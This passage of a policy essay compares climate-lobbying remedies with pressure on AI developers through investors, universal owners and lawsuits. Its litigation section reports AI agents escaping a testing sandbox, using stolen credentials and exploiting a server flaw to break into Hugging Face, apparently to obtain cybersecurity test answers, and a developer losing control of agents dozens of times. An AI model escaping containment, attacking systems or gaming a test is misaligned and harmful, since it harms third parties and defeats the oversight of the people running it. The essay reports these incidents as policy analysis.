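But investors have shown no sign of demanding a lower price in return for their lack of influence. Two days before its shares began trading, Anthropic expected to sell them for between $70 and $78. It sold more shares than it had planned, at $83 each. SpaceX's stock rose 67% in its first three trading sessions. It then fell by more than 20%, which National Law Review attributes to analysts' caution and financial pressure as well as to anger about governance. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that help explain why investors would buy shares without insisting on a vote. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by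 2.4 points.

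## When the product itself is the source of the risk

Giving outside shareholders more votes would change little if they sided with management anyway, as most have on AI. If AI is a company's core product, a rule to limit its dangers may also restrict the business, which may explain why these shareholders have backed management.

Carbon emissions are an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in its price. An AI catastrophe would be one too, even though AI risk comes from the core product. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) points out that a major AI disaster could harm a large part of society that had no dealings with the company or its customers, and concludes that AI companies will probably spend too little on preventing one. *The AI risk repository* (2024) compares profit-focused AI developers with the fossil fuel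 industry for the same reason. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what the whole insurance industry can cover. Victims would bear any losses that the insurers and the company could not pay.

Most of the damage from oil comes from customers using the industry's core product as intended. They buy petrol to burn it, and burning it releases carbon.

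A risk is separable if a company could stop causing the harm and still sell its main product. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2023) retells a clear case that the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920. Factory smoke left London with only 12% of the sunlight it could have had. Existing equipment could make a chimney practically smokeless, but factory owners bought too little of it because their neighbours paid for the laundry, the damaged buildings and the extra lamps. The smoke was not part of what the factories sold, so a rule against it would have cost owners only the price of the equipment.

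### How far four kinds of company can separate the harm

A consumer goods company is like Pigou's factory. It can buy clean electricity, switch to cleaner delivery vans and keep selling soap. Some of its emissions come from suppliers and are harder to cut, but none of these emissions are part of what customers want from the soap.

A coal-burning utility sells electricity, and its customers can't tell which fuel produced it. The risk can in principle be separated from the product, but the company would have to write off power stations that still earn money and build new ones. How practical that is depends on the price of the alternatives, so it can change within a decade.

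An oil producer can prevent only a small part of the harm it causes without selling less oil. It can stop methane leaking from its wells, for instance, but it can't do much about the carbon in the oil.

The AI developer is the hardest to classify, because whether the risk can be separated from the product depends on the harm. A developer can train a model to refuse requests for malware and still sell it to programmers, though this separation is imperfect, since a model that finds security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker. The risk that highly capable systems escape human control is much closer to the oil case, because the greater capability that creates the risk is also what the developer sells.

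*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, is one attempt to measure how much of the risk is separable. The experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, then judged them again assuming that companies and governments had adopted cost-effective safeguards. Expected severity fell for all 24, so the experts evidently think developers could remove some of the danger and stay in business. But they still put the probability of catastrophe above 5% for every risk and above 10% for five. These are opinions about an imagined future, and the safeguards included government action, so the survey can't show how much a developer could achieve alone.

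Anthropic's plans make the remaining risk even harder to separate. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as relying on "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this. Nolan reports that Anthropic also told investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research, and that a misaligned model could undermine that work. The company therefore expects to beat its rivals through a process it considers especially dangerous.

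### When a company gains by changing its lobbying

Separability matters for lobbying because it determines how much a company loses when a rule passes. Let *L* be the profit that the rule threatens, after the company has adapted as cheaply as it can. Let *C* be the cost of being seen as misaligned, in the form of customers, recruits and investors who leave or demand better terms. A company that cares only about profit changes its lobbying when

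*C* > *L*

The condition leaves out the cost of lobbying because that cost is trivial. Leippold and colleagues estimate that US-listed companies that lobby on climate spend an average of $267,000 a year lobbying against climate policy.

The figures below are invented to show how the condition works. Each company earns $1,000 million a year, and all amounts are in millions of dollars a year.

| Company | Proposed rule | Profit threatened (*L*) | Cost of being seen as misaligned (*C*) | Does it change its lobbying? |
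|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer goods company | Carbon tax | 20 | 50 | Yes |
| Coal-burning utility | Carbon tax | 150 | 60 | No |
| Oil producer | Carbon tax | 500 | 60 | No |
| AI developer | Safety tests before release | 100 | 150 | Yes |
| AI developer | Limit on how capable models may be | 700 | 150 | No |

The AI developer has two rows because one company can face both a separable and an inseparable version of the same danger. Its *C* is high because we assume it markets itself as the careful choice. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* describes safety as central to Anthropic's brand and lists damage to business customers' trust among the consequences of a failure. A developer without such a reputation might have a *C* of 20, in which case it would oppose even the tests.

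Shareholder proposals, reviews and scores all work by raising *C*. They can do little about *L*, which falls when engineers find a cheaper substitute or a government subsidizes one. If cheap solar power cut the utility's *L* from 150 to 40, the same pressure that had failed before would succeed.

The condition also explains why the climate remedies led companies to disclose their lobbying more often than to change their positions. A company that publishes a report on its lobbying gives up almost no profit, so a small *C* is enough. Chevron could agree to publish one after its shareholders' vote in 2020 without conceding anything about oil.

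In this form the condition is too strict, because it assumes that the company's lobbying decides whether the rule passes. If lobbying instead lowers the rule's chance of passing by *q*, opposing the rule is worth only *q* × *L*, and the company changes course when *C* > *q* × *L*. Meng and Rode estimated that lobbying lowered the Waxman-Markey bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points. With *q* at 0.13, opposition is worth about 20 to the utility, 65 to the oil producer and 91 to the AI developer facing a limit on capability. Only the oil producer would still gain by opposing the rule. The developer would continue its opposition if it thought its lobbying could lower the limit's chance of passing by more than about 21 points.

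So pressure can still move a company whose product is inseparable from the risk, but more is needed, and the increase is largest for a company that expects its lobbying to work.

### Which companies lobby against climate policy

Evidence from climate lobbying fits the idea that companies lobby for policies that profit them. Leippold and colleagues studied federal lobbying by US-listed companies from 2001 to 2025. Oil and natural gas companies spent the most lobbying against climate policy, about $262 million, followed by utilities at $251 million. Companies with more carbon-intensive businesses spent more against it relative to their size, while companies with more green patents spent more in favour.

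Utilities also spent more than any other industry on lobbying for climate policy. The split between fossil-fuel and nuclear utilities explains at least part of this. Predicting a company's lobbying therefore requires knowing how a particular rule would affect that company, not just which industry it is in.

Leippold and colleagues had to infer each company's position on climate, because lobbying reports seldom reveal it. They counted climate lobbying as hostile if the company's executives gave at least 75% of their political donations to Republicans, and as favourable if the same share went to Democrats. Where the executives' donations were inconclusive, the researchers used the lobbyists' donations. This method could mistake party loyalty for a position on climate. When the researchers checked their labels, they broadly matched InfluenceMap's assessments, companies' own survey answers and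 the minority of reports that did reveal a position. The labels should be good enough to compare groups of companies, though I would not trust them for a single company.

Share prices give a rough idea of what companies thought they were protecting. Investors evidently believed *L* was real, because shares in companies that lobbied against climate policy rose around the failure of the Waxman-Markey bill and fell around the announcement of the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest US climate law.

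The evidence on whether pressure worked less well on carbon-intensive companies is poor. InfluenceMap consistently rated North American oil and gas companies worst, but a company that starts with a poor rating can still respond to pressure. A proper test would compare how much lobbying changed at heavy and light emitters, with and without investor pressure. Leippold and colleagues did not run that test, and Hastreiter's study of Climate Action 100+ did not measure lobbying.

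Ownership might also explain part of the poor record. Tallarita examined 253 oil, gas and coal companies in a global share index and found that insiders own more than 5% of the shares in two-thirds of them. Outside the United States, Canada and Britain, insiders own more than 20% in 94% of the companies. But ownership cannot be the main reason for the bad scores in North America, where large insider stakes are less common. More plausible explanations there are the product and a political climate in which companies face few consequences for opposing climate rules.

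Pressure may even backfire. Leippold and colleagues cite a finding by Fich and Xu that companies which went green involuntarily gave more money to traditionalist politicians to reduce the burden of compliance. So a campaign that forces a company to change its conduct but ignores its lobbying can give it a new reason to lobby.

### When regulation hurts rivals more

So far *L* has been a loss. It can also be negative, and then a company gains from the rule that supposedly restrains it.

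Suppose a rule requires safety tests that cost every developer $100 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a leader with $10 billion, but half for a start-up with $200 million, which would probably close. If the leader gains $130 million in profit from the customers of developers that closed, its *L* is 100 − 130, or −30. The leader would then support the rule even if nobody cared whether its lobbying matched its warnings. These numbers are invented too, but fixed costs do weigh more on small companies.

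Companies outside AI also lobby to disadvantage competitors. A nuclear operator that favours a carbon tax, for example, stands to gain at the expense of coal. Leippold and colleagues cite work by Neretina showing that companies that do not lobby lose market value around the passage of federal laws their competitors lobbied on. An AI developer's support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that it believes its own warnings.

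Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, is suspicious of Anthropic. The company opposed California's SB 1047 and endorsed SB 53, which Lansing calls far weaker. Lansing also cites a Politico report that Anthropic was quietly promoting its own bill in Congress in October 2026. The bill would let the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people. Lansing concludes that Anthropic does not want to lose control of regulation.

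A wish to keep out small rivals is a reasonable suspicion, but it explains this record poorly. SB 1047's threshold of $100 million in development costs would have spared most start-ups, because a high threshold affects only the leading companies and those about to join them. Anthropic's choices fit a simpler explanation, that it supports rules that place little burden on it. A power to block models about to cause dozens of deaths would rarely be used, so a company could support it with little burden, whether sincerely or cynically.

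In passages that Lansing quotes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it published before listing, the company told investors that the rules it advocates could "slow our growth relative to competitors". It also said that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than less transparent companies. Both statements contradict the idea that regulation simply protects Anthropic from its rivals. However, Anthropic warned only that industry-wide standards for using AI to speed up AI development could slow its growth, not that they would put it behind competitors.

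These warnings deserve limited weight because lawyers list almost every risk in a prospectus. Buyers can sue over a risk that was left out, but they can hardly sue over one that was included needlessly. Nolan counts about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300 pages. The warnings establish that advocacy could cost Anthropic something, but they don't estimate how much.

Better evidence comes from harm a developer has already suffered. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to allow all lawful uses of its models, which included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic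 has asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that customers might delay or avoid purchases however the case ends.

That dispute was about Anthropic's terms for selling its models, not its lobbying, but the company expects similar treatment for its policy positions. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company listed investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and visa trouble for its staff. Anthropic also told investors that it expects to continue its advocacy.

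The condition for changing course therefore needs another term, *B*, the cost of political backlash against a company that supports a rule. The company changes its lobbying only when *C* > *L* + *B*. In the table, the developer accepted safety tests because 150 exceeds 100, but a backlash costing 60 would raise the threshold to 160 and reverse that decision. Climate campaigners have mostly tried to punish companies whose lobbying contradicts their public statements, but a developer may also be punished for lobbying in line with its statements.

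A developer's sincerity matters to anyone pressing it mainly because it helps predict what the developer will do when the costs change. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, similarly says the real test of Anthropic's public purpose comes when public benefit "becomes costly". To predict what a company will do then, it helps to ask which provisions it supports, who would bear the cost, and whether it ever backs one that costs it more than it costs its rivals. Knowing that it supports "regulation" in general is little help.

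### The universal owner argument

If a company profits from the activity that creates the risk, pressure to change might come from investors whose wealth does not depend on that one company. A universal owner is an investor so diversified that when one company harms the economy, the investor's other holdings lose value. The largest institutional investors together hold almost 80% of the US stock market, according to *Will Systematic Stewardship Save the Planet?*. When an oil company in such a portfolio adds to flooding, the insurers, farms and factories in the same portfolio pay for some of the damage.

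A universal owner should want an oil company to give up profit whenever the rest of the portfolio gains more than the oil company loses. *The Future of Disclosure* (Coffee, 2021) concludes optimistically that "Owning the market, the 'universal' shareholder will protect the market." This argument matters here because it applies even when the risk cannot be separated from the product. Unlike the other climate remedies, it gives an investor a selfish reason to ask a company to sell less of its main product.

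Tallarita replies that the selfish reason is far too weak. Index funds, which buy every share in a market index, own mostly large listed companies, so they bear none of the damage to households or small firms. Their investments are also weighted towards rich countries. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but supply only 8% of the revenues of the companies held by BlackRock's thirty largest exchange-traded funds.

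Discounting weakens the incentive further. Economists mostly discount future climate damage at 1% to 3% a year, while the stock market discounts future profits at 7% or more. Tallarita imagines a fund that owns 1% of the global economy and could prevent $1 trillion of market-wide damage in 2150. The fund should be willing to spend $809 million in 2023 at a 2% discount rate, but no more than $2 million at 7%.

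Fund managers also face conflicts between their own funds. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street each run many funds with different holdings. Tallarita estimates that a measure that hurt oil companies but helped the market as a whole would lose money for many of the funds with the largest stakes in ExxonMobil. The manager owes a duty to the investors in those funds too.

Madison Condon, a law professor who helped develop the universal owner argument, accepts some of this. ECGI's *The battle for investor influence*, a review of a lecture she gave in 2025, reports that she compared BlackRock's own financial exposure to climate losses, about $8.2 billion, with the damage to society from its investments, which could exceed $900 billion. On those figures, BlackRock would bear less than 1% of the harm. But Condon also argues that economic models understate catastrophic damage, which would mean investors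 have more at stake than they think.

The law adds obstacles. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a case about Meta, a Delaware court held that directors owe their duty to their own company, not to its shareholders' wider portfolios. Republican state attorneys general have sued the three big index managers under antitrust law, alleging that they colluded against fossil fuels. Condon doubts that the suits will succeed but says they have already made investors more cautious. She thinks directors who choose to cut emissions after informed deliberation remain fairly safe, because courts defer to business judgment.

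Gosling (2025), in *Universal Owners and Climate Change*, reduces the dispute to two tests: whether a goal would be profitable across the whole portfolio, and whether investors could achieve it. He finds that the 1.5°C goal may not be the most profitable target for a diversified investor, and that investors have limited power to reach it anyway.

### Would universal owners restrain AI developers?

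The objection about time is much weaker for AI. If the $1 trillion of damage in Tallarita's example came after ten years instead of 127, the same fund should spend about $8.2 billion to prevent it at a 2% discount rate and $5.1 billion at 7%. Discounting at the stock market's higher rate would therefore remove more than a third of the incentive, compared with almost all of it in the climate example. The bias towards rich countries also matters less, since an AI catastrophe would harm them too.

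But universal owners stand to lose far more from restraining AI than from restraining oil. Index funds hold companies in proportion to their market value, and Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia are among the most valuable in the world. The funds also own part of Anthropic through Amazon's and Google's stakes in it. A broad fund loses little when oil companies give up profits, but its losses if AI companies did the same could exceed the gains to the rest of its holdings.

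In another invented example, a fund has 30% of its money in companies whose value depends on AI, and a strict limit on capability would cut that value by 10%. The limit would therefore cost the fund 3% of its portfolio. If the only benefit is a lower chance of human extinction, which would wipe out the whole portfolio, the fund should support the limit if it lowers that chance by more than 3 percentage points.

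Whether the fund should support the limit depends on how likely it thinks extinction is. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. An investor who accepted the 10% figure and expected the limit to halve the risk would gain 5% of the portfolio and pay 3%. An investor who put the risk at 1% could not support the limit even if it removed the danger entirely, because the gain would be only 1% of the portfolio, less than the 3% cost.

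A common reply is that investors will ignore the risk of extinction because extinction would leave no portfolio to protect. This is right about buying and selling. Every investment is worthless if everyone is dead, so moving money from Anthropic to a supermarket protects no one, and share prices give little warning of the danger. The threat to sell, which was the main option left to shareholders without votes, is therefore ineffective against this particular risk.

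The reply is wrong about engagement, because a shareholder who persuades a developer to be more careful makes the portfolio more likely to survive, which is worth money today. I suspect fund managers will still neglect engagement. Their clients judge them against other managers, so none of them would lose clients over a disaster that ruined them all equally.

Even a perfectly rational universal owner would accept more danger than the public should, because the most it can lose from extinction is its portfolio. The fund in the example would reject a limit that lowered the chance of extinction by 2 percentage points, although with about 8 billion people alive, that reduction would prevent 160 million expected deaths. Condon's BlackRock comparison also shows a gap between financial loss and social harm, but in this example the harm is the loss of human lives.

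Gosling's other test, whether investors could achieve the goal, is also hard to meet. Founders can outvote outsiders at most leading developers, and under *McRitchie*, Meta's directors have no duty to consider its shareholders' other holdings. Anthropic's directors have somewhat more freedom because the company is a public benefit corporation. Britain's financial regulator is also asking more of investors. Sustainable Investor's *A new system for stewardship* reports that the regulator wants firms to identify and respond to market-wide risks, but acknowledges that this is harder than ordinary engagement and creates conflicts of interest that are more difficult to manage.

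The argument works better for disasters that people survive. An AI-enabled cyberattack on payment systems would hurt banks, shops and airlines in the same portfolio, and safety tests before release would cost developers much less than a limit on capability. If the tests took 1% off the value of the fund's AI holdings, they would cost it 0.3% of the portfolio. They would pay for themselves if they made a disaster that destroyed a tenth of the portfolio just over 3 percentage points less likely. Gosling is similarly modest on climate, recommending engagement with realistic goals and support for better public policy. A universal owner could have purely financial reasons to ask an AI developer to stop lobbying against safety tests, even if it hoped the developer would keep building more capable models.

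## When most of the harm has not happened yet

Climate investors could point to floods and failed harvests as evidence that climate change would cost them money. AI developers warn mainly of unprecedented disasters. One argument against applying climate remedies to AI is that this lack of precedent weakens lawsuits and leaves no benchmark for scoring lobbying.

Harm has occurred when someone has died, fallen ill or lost money. It is measurably under way when records show a trend that leads to these outcomes. Harm that fits neither description is a forecast.

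| | Climate in the mid-1990s | Climate today | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has occurred | Little that scientists could blame on emissions | Deaths, crop losses and property damage that scientists partly attribute to warming | Break-ins by AI agents, and deaths that families and states blame on chatbots |
| Measurably under way | Rising carbon dioxide and about half a degree of warming | About 1.4°C of warming and rising seas | Repeated escapes of AI agents from their developers' control |
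| Forecast | Nearly all the damage | Much worse damage if emissions continue | Mass-casualty attacks, permanent loss of control, human extinction |

AI now looks more like climate change in the 1990s than climate change today. In 1995 the IPCC concluded only that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence" on the climate. The climate lobbying of that decade may therefore be the fair comparison for today's AI lobbying, and it is discouraging. The Global Climate Coalition, a group of oil, coal, car and other companies, fought binding cuts in emissions. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol.

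BP left the coalition in the late 1990s, and Shell and Ford followed, all before much damage was visible. But when the coalition disbanded in 2002, after President Bush had rejected Kyoto, it said it had served its purpose. Investors only began seriously pressing companies about climate lobbying around 2017, so nobody has really tried these remedies on a danger that was still mostly forecast.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe also have a weaker basis than the climate forecasts of the 1990s. Climate scientists extrapolated from the carbon dioxide in the air, which they had measured since 1958. AI forecasters can count escapes, but nobody knows how many, or what kind, would precede a catastrophe. But evidence about AI is arriving faster than evidence about the climate did, in months rather than decades.

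### What visible harm supplies

Visible harm helps a campaign because it persuades people that the danger is real, gives investors a financial reason to care, and creates injured parties who can sue. The best-known AI incident so far is a good test of how much of this help critics of AI developers have.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little human direction. OpenAI had meant to confine these agents to a sandbox, a testing environment cut off from the internet. They got out, used stolen credentials and found a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). California alleges in its lawsuit that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and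 a half days (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

Nobody involved disputes that the break-in happened, and OpenAI's spokesman told Boone that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge. The parties disagree about what the incident shows. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and says the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The nonprofits that sued five developers in November call such incidents "just the beginning" of something the developers cannot control.

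The cause of the break-in matters for lobbying. If the cause was a bad sandbox, the risk can be separated from capability, and a developer can endorse strict testing rules while opposing limits on capability. If the cause was that capable models are inherently hard to control, better sandboxes only delay the problem. The break-in showed that agents can escape and attack strangers, which many people doubted a year earlier, but it did not show which laws a worried company ought to support.

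The direct damage was small. Xinhua reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face and that no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications were affected. The legal penalties are harder to estimate. California is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court treated 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted one violation for each of a million Californians who had received a false assurance, they would total $5 billion. California courts have accepted high counts of violations before. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

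Investors have not acted as if they feared the larger figure, or a comparable one at OpenAI's rivals. Four months after the break-in, buyers paid more for Anthropic's shares than the company had expected. Unlike flood losses, five datasets do not show up in a diversified portfolio.

Hugging Face and the owners of those datasets have suffered an injury that a court would recognize, and so have many people with quite different complaints. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state cited the suicide of Adam Raine, aged 16, after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the alleged use of ChatGPT by the man accused of a mass shooting at Florida State University. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more state attorneys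 general and five sets of private plaintiffs sued over two days in October.

AI now has victims who can sue, but most of them complain of harm to users, while the most contested bills concern catastrophes. A person who fears only a catastrophe has a much weaker position, because federal courts require an injury that has happened or is "certainly impending". The Supreme Court applied that standard in 2013 to people who feared government surveillance. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubted anyone could sue over existential risk before disaster strikes.

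State courts can be more open, which helps explain why both November lawsuits are in San Francisco Superior Court. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The attorney general can enforce it without showing any injury, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court held that an organization can meet this requirement by spending resources to counter a practice that threatens its existing mission. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits claim the developers' advancing models forced the groups to divert resources from other planned work, a claim presumably meant to satisfy that requirement.

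### How the climate deception cases have fared

A deception claim seems well suited to future harm because the wrong is the false statement, which the company has already made. In climate cases, plaintiffs typically allege that oil companies learned from their own scientists that burning oil would heat the planet, told the public the science was uncertain, and so delayed the response.

New York brought the first of these cases to reach trial, and lost. It sued ExxonMobil in 2018 under the Martin Act, a state securities law that does not require prosecutors to prove that a company intended to deceive or that anyone relied on its statements. The state alleged that ExxonMobil told investors it planned for future climate rules by assuming one cost for carbon, while its planners often used a lower one or none. It did not accuse the company of denying climate science. In December 2019 the judge,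 Barry Ostrager, ruled that the state had not shown that ExxonMobil's statements would have misled a reasonable investor. No investor had testified to being misled. Ostrager added that the decision did not excuse ExxonMobil from responsibility for its part in climate change.

The ruling shows that it can be hard to sue a company over a gap between what it says and what it does. New York had two sets of numbers from the same company and still lost, because an inconsistency is not a legal wrong unless it matters to the people who hear it. A plaintiff who cited OpenAI's letter opposing SB 1047 and Altman's calls for regulation would need to show that the contradiction mattered to someone buying a subscription or a share.

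Other cases have gone further but have not yet produced much. Massachusetts accused ExxonMobil in 2019 of deceiving consumers as well as investors, and the state's highest court refused to dismiss the case in 2022. Honolulu sued several oil companies in 2020 for the cost of damage from rising seas and other effects of warming, and in January 2025 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal. Judges elsewhere, including in New Jersey, have dismissed similar suits. In February 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear an appeal by Suncor and ExxonMobil against a suit by Boulder, Colorado. The companies argue that federal law bars local governments from suing over the effects of global emissions. If they win, most claims for climate damages will probably fail, though a consumer case like Massachusetts's might survive.

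When the Court took up Boulder's case, no oil company had yet paid damages after a trial over climate deception. AI campaigners who copy these lawsuits are therefore adopting a remedy that was unproven even for climate and has so far led mostly to procedural disputes.

### Why lobbying itself is hard to sue over

None of these cases treats lobbying as the legal wrong, mainly because of the Noerr-Pennington doctrine. In *Noerr* (1961), truckers sued a group of railroads that had run a publicity campaign for laws against heavy trucks. The railroads' publicists had disguised much of the campaign as the work of independent citizens' groups. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to an attempt to influence legislation, even a deceptive one meant to ruin a competitor. In *Pennington* (1965), the Court gave the same protection to a union and large coal companies that had lobbied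 executive officials.

Courts have since extended the doctrine beyond antitrust to many other claims, because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. A court will not punish a company merely for telling the public that AI might kill everyone and then asking a senator to vote against a safety bill.

The protection does not cover a sham, such as a baseless lawsuit filed only to burden a rival, or ordinary advertising to customers, even if the company also hopes it will influence legislators. In the government's racketeering case against the tobacco companies, a federal appeals court held in 2009 that the doctrine does not protect deliberate fraud. It is unclear how far that exception applies to legislative lobbying, since the campaign in *Noerr* was itself deceptive. The exception would rarely help against an AI developer anyway. OpenAI, for example, opposed SB 1047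 in an open letter, which a plaintiff could hardly call a fraud on the legislature.

In an antitrust case from September 2026, subscribers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which they say made their subscriptions less valuable. But they do not object to the companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency to regulate AI, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Developers that want to slow down together are thus on safer legal ground if they lobby for a law than if they agree among themselves. This is one of the few places where legal incentives help campaigners who want developers to support such laws.

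A company can also voluntarily give up its legal protection for lobbying. In the 1998 settlement with 46 US states, the big tobacco companies agreed to close their main trade association, the Tobacco Institute, and to stop opposing certain kinds of state law against youth smoking. A court could not easily have ordered them to stop opposing those laws, but the states obtained this concession because they had a strong claim for the cost of treating sick smokers. A state with a strong claim against an AI developer could ask for similar terms, which may be the most direct way to change the developer's lobbying through a lawsuit.

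### Suing a company that announced the danger

The classic deception theory requires that the company hid the danger, which is hard to argue if it told everyone about it. Climate plaintiffs have already run into this problem. New York City sued ExxonMobil, BP, Shell and the American Petroleum Institute under its consumer protection law, and a judge dismissed the case in January 2025. She reasoned that the city could not say consumers were well aware that fossil fuels cause climate change and also claim that the companies had duped them by not disclosing it.

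AI developers have warned more publicly about their product's dangers than oil companies ever did, so the plaintiffs in the November lawsuits needed a different legal theory, and they found two.

California's suit, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI lied about its safeguards rather than about the danger. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Bonta concedes that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. He argues that it deceived the public by saying that it watched its models closely and tested them in secure sandboxes. He alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more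 than 80 times in testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

Bonta also calls OpenAI's conduct a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that a whole community shares. This claim suits future harm well because the usual remedy is abatement, in which the court orders the defendant to remove the hazard. California counties brought the same claim against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, largely to clean up homes before more children fell ill. In the pending case, Bonta wants OpenAI to end the alleged practices and hand over any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for an industry-wide problem, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

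By contrast, the plaintiffs in the suit of 12 November accept the warnings as true. Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under the same competition law. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they list the developers' statements about catastrophic risk and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world", Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", Musk on "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors about uninsurable losses.

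Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also allege a public nuisance, citing both past incidents and future harm. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. These include building AI that improves itself and deploying systems that can escape control, but not lobbying. The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no response from any defendant.

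Oil plaintiffs spent years looking for internal memos to prove what executives knew, whereas the nonprofits could fill several pages with public quotations. But knowledge is only part of the case, and some of the quotations are weak evidence of it. Altman made the 2015 remark months before OpenAI existed, and a forecast about a technology is not an admission that a particular product is unsafe. The nonprofits must also persuade a judge to halt an industry when legislators have not agreed on safety standards for it. California's case looks much stronger because, to win on deception, it needs to show only that OpenAI made specific claims about its safeguards that were false and likely to mislead.

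Florida's case is closer to the classic theory. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company while falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe. In September 2026 the state asked for a temporary order against new models without independent guardrails, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). The motion was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI's spokesman responded that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place. Fortune had reported the pause two days before Stan's article and linked it to another escape from a sandbox, so the litigation may not have caused it.

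Lawsuits like these could still affect lobbying indirectly, by changing what a company stands to lose from a new law. If a court ordered OpenAI to secure its testing, a statute with the same requirement would cost OpenAI almost nothing extra and would impose the expense on its rivals too. In the earlier condition, the order would reduce *L*. OpenAI's responses to Florida and California are consistent with this, since the company asked for industry-wide standards in both.

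If a frank warning about risk is used as evidence in a complaint, company lawyers will advise executives to give fewer such warnings. That would close the say-do gap by weakening what a company says about risk instead of improving what it lobbies for. Securities law pushes listed developers to disclose risks, but OpenAI is under less of that pressure.

### Whether the warnings are themselves a lobbying strategy

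Some critics think it is a mistake to hold developers to their warnings at all, because the warnings serve the industry. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other researchers replied that the letter focused on imagined risks and ignored present harms, such as worker exploitation and the taking of data. That June, a *Nature* editorial argued that talk of doomsday helps technology companies by encouraging an arms race and letting their executives dominate the debate over regulation.

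The view is plausible as a claim about lobbying. Legislators have limited time, and a developer would rather they spent it on hypothetical superintelligence than on copyright, discrimination or teenagers' mental health. Rules about catastrophe may also cost developers little for years, while a rule about training data would cost them money immediately. OpenAI's record in Europe fits this view. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the EU against treating its general-purpose models as high-risk, while Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation.

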